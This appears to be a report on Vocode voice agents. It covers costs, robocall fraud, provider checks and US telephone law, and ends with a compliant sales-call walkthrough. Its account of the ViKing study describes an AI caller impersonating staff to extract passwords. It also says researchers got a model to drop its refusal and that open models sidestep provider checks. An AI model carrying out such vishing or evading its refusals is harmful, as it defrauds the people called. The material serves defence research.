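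The benchmark covers only one banking task, uses synthetic callers and relies on a single LLM judge that nobody has checked against human ratings. All the researchers work for Veris AI, which runs the testing platform. The callers also seem more patient than real ones, because an agent with a median response time of almost 16 seconds still completed 64.0 percent of its calls.

A small team can use the method without the platform. For the garage, a tester creates a booking for Monday, phones the agent and asks to move it to Thursday. The call passes if the database then holds one booking, on Thursday, and the agent confirmed the change only after the booking service had accepted it. Other test calls should cover a wrong name, a change of mind halfway through and a booking service that takes longer than ten seconds.

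The team should repeat these calls before drawing conclusions. With 100 calls and a true success rate of 70 percent, chance typically moves the result by four or five points, so a rise from 70 to 74 percent after a new prompt may not be due to the prompt.

### The cost of a five-minute call

In October 2026, Twilio charged $0.0085 a minute to receive a local call in the United States and $0.0140 to make one. Deepgram charges $0.29 an hour for live transcription with its Nova-3 model. An April 2024 copy of Twilio's *Programmable Voice Pricing* lists additional charges of $0.0040 a minute for the audio stream and $0.0075 a call for answering-machine detection, but both prices may have changed.

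The cost of the LLM and the synthesizer depends on how much the agent says. Meyer and colleagues estimated $0.045 for a typical 85-second call on Pipecat, covering transcription, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and a voice from ElevenLabs. At that rate, a five-minute call would cost about $0.159, of which Deepgram's rate accounts for $0.024.

| Charge for five minutes | Inbound | Outbound |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line | $0.043 | $0.070 |
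| Audio stream | $0.020 | $0.020 |
| Transcription | $0.024 | $0.024 |
| LLM and synthesizer (estimate) | $0.134 | $0.134 |
| Answering-machine detection | none | $0.008 |
| Total | $0.221 | $0.256 |

A Vocode agent with an Azure voice and a different LLM would cost somewhat more or less. Long calls may also cost more than this scaling suggests, because the program usually resends the whole conversation to the LLM at each turn. The totals leave out number rental, servers and staff.

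Failed calls cost money too. If the agent resolves 71 percent of inbound calls, as Pipecat's did in the benchmark, each resolved call costs about $0.31, not counting the cost of people to handle the rest.

Scaled in the same way, the benchmark estimates that Vapi, which avoids self-hosting, costs about $0.40 for a five-minute call before phone charges, or $0.24 more than Pipecat. At 10,000 such calls a month, self-hosting would save about $2,400. A team using Vocode would have to pay for the servers and the engineer who keeps the fork working out of those savings.

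## Preventing spam, scams and impersonation by automated callers

Automated calls can cause harm in three ways. Unwanted bulk calls waste people's time even when everything the caller says is true. Fraud tricks people into giving up money or information. Impersonation makes a call seem to come from a particular person or institution, such as a relative or a bank. One call can do all three, but a remedy for one may do little against the others. For example, a do-not-call list would help a garage avoid annoying people with tyre offers, but a scammer would ignore it.

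People in the United States received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Many robocalls, such as medical reminders, are lawful and useful, so the number of unwanted calls is lower. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, though scammers most often contacted people by text message.

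Impersonation calls can aim to influence an election rather than to get money. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The call suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

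None of the scam investigations described below has a known link to Vocode. This is only weak evidence that scammers have not used it, because victims cannot tell from a voice which library is behind it, and people who host the library themselves don't have to report anything to Vocode.

### The ViKing experiment

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could carry out vishing, or phishing by voice, without a human caller. The researchers republished the study under a new title at the ASIA CCS security conference in 2025. Their system, ViKing, was much like a Vocode agent but did not use Vocode. They wrote about 1,000 lines of their own code to connect Twilio, Google's speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and voices from ElevenLabs.

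The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each participant received invented information, including the chief executive's direct number and the secretary's password and social security number. ViKing then phoned each participant three times. Two calls were harmless. In the third, ViKing posed as a business partner, an IT specialist or a member of the personnel department and tried to obtain one of the three secrets. The participants did not know the callers were software.

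Four groups of 60 received increasingly strong warnings:

| Instructions | Participants who disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 (77%) |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) |
| A new video saying that phone scammers had already targeted the company | 20 (33%) |

The figures for the two middle groups come from subtracting the failed attempts the researchers list. Overall, 124 people, or 52 percent, disclosed the secret. The largest drop came when the instructions gave examples, which suggests that staff benefit from a list of things they should never give out. The last two groups differ by only three people, which could easily be due to chance.

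Another defence was to move the request to a different channel. Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing to ViKing, 48 offered to transfer the call or asked for an email.

Recognizing that the caller was AI helped less. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82 percent of participants said they had realized this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 52 percent disclosed the secret, at least a third of all participants must have disclosed it and also said they had recognized the AI. Some may have recognized it only on a harmless call, and hindsight may have inflated the 82 percent figure. Still, requiring AI callers to identify themselves would probably not stop fraud by itself, even if scammers complied.

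An average scam call cost $0.39. Dividing that by the success rate gives about $0.50 per success against unwarned participants and $1.16 against those with the strongest warning. The participants had signed up to take the calls. A real campaign would have other costs, such as finding targets and calling people who don't pick up.

The real success rate is unknown because the study used role-play. Participants lost nothing by revealing an invented password, and their job in the study was to help callers. Real employees might guard their own details more carefully, or they might be less alert because nobody has just briefed them. The study also had no human callers, so it cannot show how ViKing compares with a human scammer.

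ViKing also had technical faults that newer voice agents may avoid. On a quarter of calls, it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply. It often interrupted people as they spelled out a password, the same endpointing problem that affects card numbers. These calls were less likely to succeed, so better endpointing would help scammers as well as honest developers.

### Evidence from real scams

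Journalists have documented scammers using commercial calling software, but it is less clear that AI spoke on the calls. 404 Media's *‘AI Call Center Software’ Is Powering a Scam Call Center* used a scam centre's internal data to show that the centre ran on Voiso, a legitimate product for customer service teams. Voiso has AI features, including voicemail detection and an "AI Dialer", but 404 Media could not tell whether the scammers used them.

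Frank on Fraud's *Scammers Exploit AI Call Center Software To Scale Up* reports that the scammers made over 80,000 calls in 18 months to countries including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They often chose people who had already lost money to fraud. One elderly man lost £20,000, and another target answered more than 24 calls in two weeks. The article also refers to AI agents, but the calls it describes appear to be conversations with human scammers. 404 Media's account is the original and is more cautious.

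Scammers also use AI for live impersonation. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, software marketed to scammers that replaces a fraudster's face during video calls on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams. A person still runs the conversation. Together with the Voiso case, this is good evidence that criminals adopt commercial tools quickly, but it does not show how often an LLM runs a scam call by itself.

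### Vocode's Do Not Call detection

Vocode's own protection against unwanted calls was modest. Vocode's *Do Not Call Detection* describes a feature of the hosted API that estimated whether the person on an outbound call had asked to go on a do-not-call list. Vocode calls it "rudimentary" and left it off by default. To use it, a customer had to set `run_do_not_call_detection` to true for each call, then check the `do_not_call_result` field in the call's record afterwards.

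Checking the National Do Not Call Registry, the US list of numbers whose owners do not want sales calls, can prevent the first unwanted call because it happens before dialling. Vocode's detection needed the person to answer, listen and object, so someone on the registry who hung up without objecting might never have triggered it.

The documented feature also didn't block the next call. The customer's own program had to read the result, save the number and check the saved list before dialling again. If the garage never retrieved the record, its agent could phone the same person the next day. The detection could also miss an indirect request such as "I've told you people before".

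A self-hosting team should build its own do-not-call list and add a person's number during the call in which they object. If the program saves the number only after the call, a crash or a failed request could lose the objection.

### Whether open code makes misuse easier

A company that hosts voice agents can suspend an abusive customer, limit the number of calls and investigate complaints. Vocode could do this with its hosted API but can't with the library, because anyone can copy the code, remove a safety feature and run it without a Vocode account. When Vocode moved features from the hosted API into the library in 2024, it gave up some control over how people used them.

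The main argument against withdrawing Vocode is that scammers don't need it. All the parts of a voice agent are sold separately, and ViKing shows that about 1,000 lines of code can join them. Withdrawing Vocode would delay a competent scammer by days or weeks at most, and Pipecat and LiveKit Agents would still be available.

That reply is strong for organized fraud but weaker for people with little skill, because a working phone server saves them the hardest part. Figueiredo and colleagues evidently thought that making such code available could matter, since they decided not to release ViKing publicly and to share it only for research, case by case. But ViKing was built for deception, while Vocode is a general library with many honest uses.

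How well hosting prevents abuse also depends on how well the host supervises its customers. Voiso's terms prohibited fraud and the company said it monitored its customers, but according to Frank on Fraud, it blocked the scam centre only after the story broke.

Publishing Vocode's code probably adds little to fraud. Its default settings matter more for careless businesses, which tend to keep them. Requiring developers to connect a do-not-call list before the library can dial would prevent many honest mistakes, though it would not stop criminals.

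### Checks by phone, model and speech providers

A self-hosted agent still needs a phone line, so the phone provider has the best opportunity to stop abuse. The Congressional Research Service describes several checks in the US network:

- Voice providers must verify a customer's identity before they let the customer make outbound calls.
- Providers must file their plans for preventing illegal robocalls in the Robocall Mitigation Database, run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.
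- A system called STIR/SHAKEN attaches a digital signature to calls on internet-based networks, to show that the caller has not faked the number.
- After someone detects illegal calls, investigators can trace them back to the provider that let them in.

Twilio refuses to place calls from numbers that a customer has neither bought nor verified. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it cannot stop an agent on a properly bought number from claiming to be the bank. A valid signature covers the number and gives no assurance about the voice or the caller's claims.

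The checks also work only if providers want to enforce them. Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* used leaked data to identify five internet-phone companies that served scam call centres in Cyprus, Bulgaria, Israel and Georgia. Qurium argues that such companies may have no interest in effective customer checks, because the scam centres pay them.

The FCC has increased pressure on providers. Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026) reports base penalties of $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for late updates, and a requirement to recertify every year. In July 2026 the FCC proposed stricter filing obligations. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

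Cutting off a provider may work better than fining a caller. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023, and many illegal calls come from abroad, where US agencies have little reach.

The LLM provider receives the agent's instructions and the conversation, so it can refuse a request or close an account. The speech provider receives every sentence it has to speak, so it can look for repeated claims that the caller is a bank. Neither provider necessarily knows whether the person being called agreed to the call.

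Refusals by the model are not enough to prevent abuse. OpenAI's model refused the first version of ViKing's instructions, but the researchers got it to cooperate. A caller can also avoid both providers by running open models, as in Vocode's offline guide. The phone provider is then the only outside company that can stop the calls.

### US law in December 2026

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC confirmed that these restrictions cover AI-generated voices in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, a ruling released on 8 February 2024. They apply even when a live person controls the artificial voice (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024).

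AI calls are still legal under the ruling if they meet the existing conditions, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out. The headline of the FCC's announcement, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", suggested a ban. The conditions concern calls that a business places, so the garage does not need prior consent for an agent that answers its own phone.

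#### Consent and the registry

A caller generally needs prior express consent to phone a mobile with an artificial voice, except in emergencies. If the call advertises something, the consent must be in writing. Artificial-voice advertising calls to home landlines also need written consent, but the rules for other landline calls are looser.

The Do Not Call Registry separately bars businesses from making sales calls to registered numbers, even with a human caller, unless they have written consent from the person or an established business relationship with them. That relationship satisfies only the registry rule, so a garage employee could phone a recent customer about new tyres in some cases where the garage's AI agent could not.

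In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with AI voices without the recipients' consent. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported on 20 October that the FCC had no plans to issue an order. Granting the request would not exempt a business's sales calls.

#### Disclosure and opt-outs

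Callers that use an artificial voice must say who they are, but no general federal rule appears to require them to say they are AI. The FCC proposed such a rule in 2024, along with a definition of AI-generated calls. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register that September, but no final version seems to have followed. In May 2026, Congress was still considering a bill that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person. Louisiana, Tennessee and Vermont passed disclosure laws in 2026 for certain AI-generated campaign messages, so callers have to check state law too.

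The FCC did change the rules for opting out. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, another Wiley alert, describes an order released on 1 October 2026, with changes due to take effect on 25 November. Callers previously had to accept any reasonable opt-out method. The order lets them choose a single method, such as an automated voice or key-press option, if they state it clearly on the call.

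Someone who opts out of a marketing call withdraws consent to all of that caller's marketing robocalls, but someone who opts out of an informational call may still receive other kinds of informational call from the same business. A business with a voice agent has little reason to insist on a single opt-out method, because the agent can recognize a clear request such as "please don't ring me again".

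#### The Air AI settlement

In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Air AI, a seller of AI calling software, for misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about likely earnings, refunds and the performance of its services. In March 2026 the FTC asked a federal court in Arizona to approve a settlement that would ban the company and its operators from selling business opportunities. The judgment was for $18 million, but the operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

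The case was about what Air AI told its customers, and the settlement shows that claims such as "this agent will pay for itself in a month" need evidence. The settlement did not decide whether AI sales calls are lawful, whether the people called had consented, or whether a software seller is responsible for its customers' calls.

### A sales call from consent to opt-out

Suppose the garage wants its agent to phone a past customer in the United States about a discount on winter tyres. The customer gave a mobile number when booking a repair and agreed to appointment reminders, but that agreement does not cover an AI sales call. The garage needs written consent to marketing calls, and it should state plainly on its form that an artificial voice may make them. The program should store the consent wording, the date and the number, and should not dial if any of these is missing.

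Next, the program checks the number against the Do Not Call Registry and the garage's own list of people who have opted out. It can still call a number on the registry if the written consent is valid, but a match is a good reason for an employee to recheck the form. It does not call a number on the garage's list unless the customer has given new consent since opting out. The program also checks the Reassigned Numbers Database, which shows whether the number has changed owners since the customer gave consent. It then calls between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. local time where the customer lives, from a number the garage owns.

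When the customer answers, the agent could say: "This is an AI assistant calling for Hill Street Garage about a tyre offer. To stop these calls, say 'stop'." The opening should also give the garage's phone number. Federal rules may not require the word "AI", but it prevents a misunderstanding and takes less than a second to say. The opt-out has to come early. *FCC AI Robocall Rules (FCC 24-17)* gives a limit of two seconds, but it is an unofficial compliance summary, so a team should check the regulation for when the time starts.

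The developer should hard-code this wording instead of letting the LLM compose it. The customer must also be able to interrupt it, which requires changing the setting in Vocode's sample agent that prevents interruptions. Vocode's phrase triggers react to the agent's words, so the developer has to write a separate check for "stop" in the transcript of the customer's speech before it reaches the LLM. The LLM can help recognize less direct requests, such as "take me off your list".

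If the customer opts out, the program saves the number straight away, confirms the request in one sentence and hangs up. It must not try to change the customer's mind or ask for a reason. The garage then stops all its automated marketing calls to that customer, including those about brakes or servicing. It can still send the appointment reminders, which the customer agreed to separately.

Before using the agent on real customers, the team should call one of its own phones, say "stop" halfway through the opening, and then schedule another sales call to the same number to check that the program blocks it.
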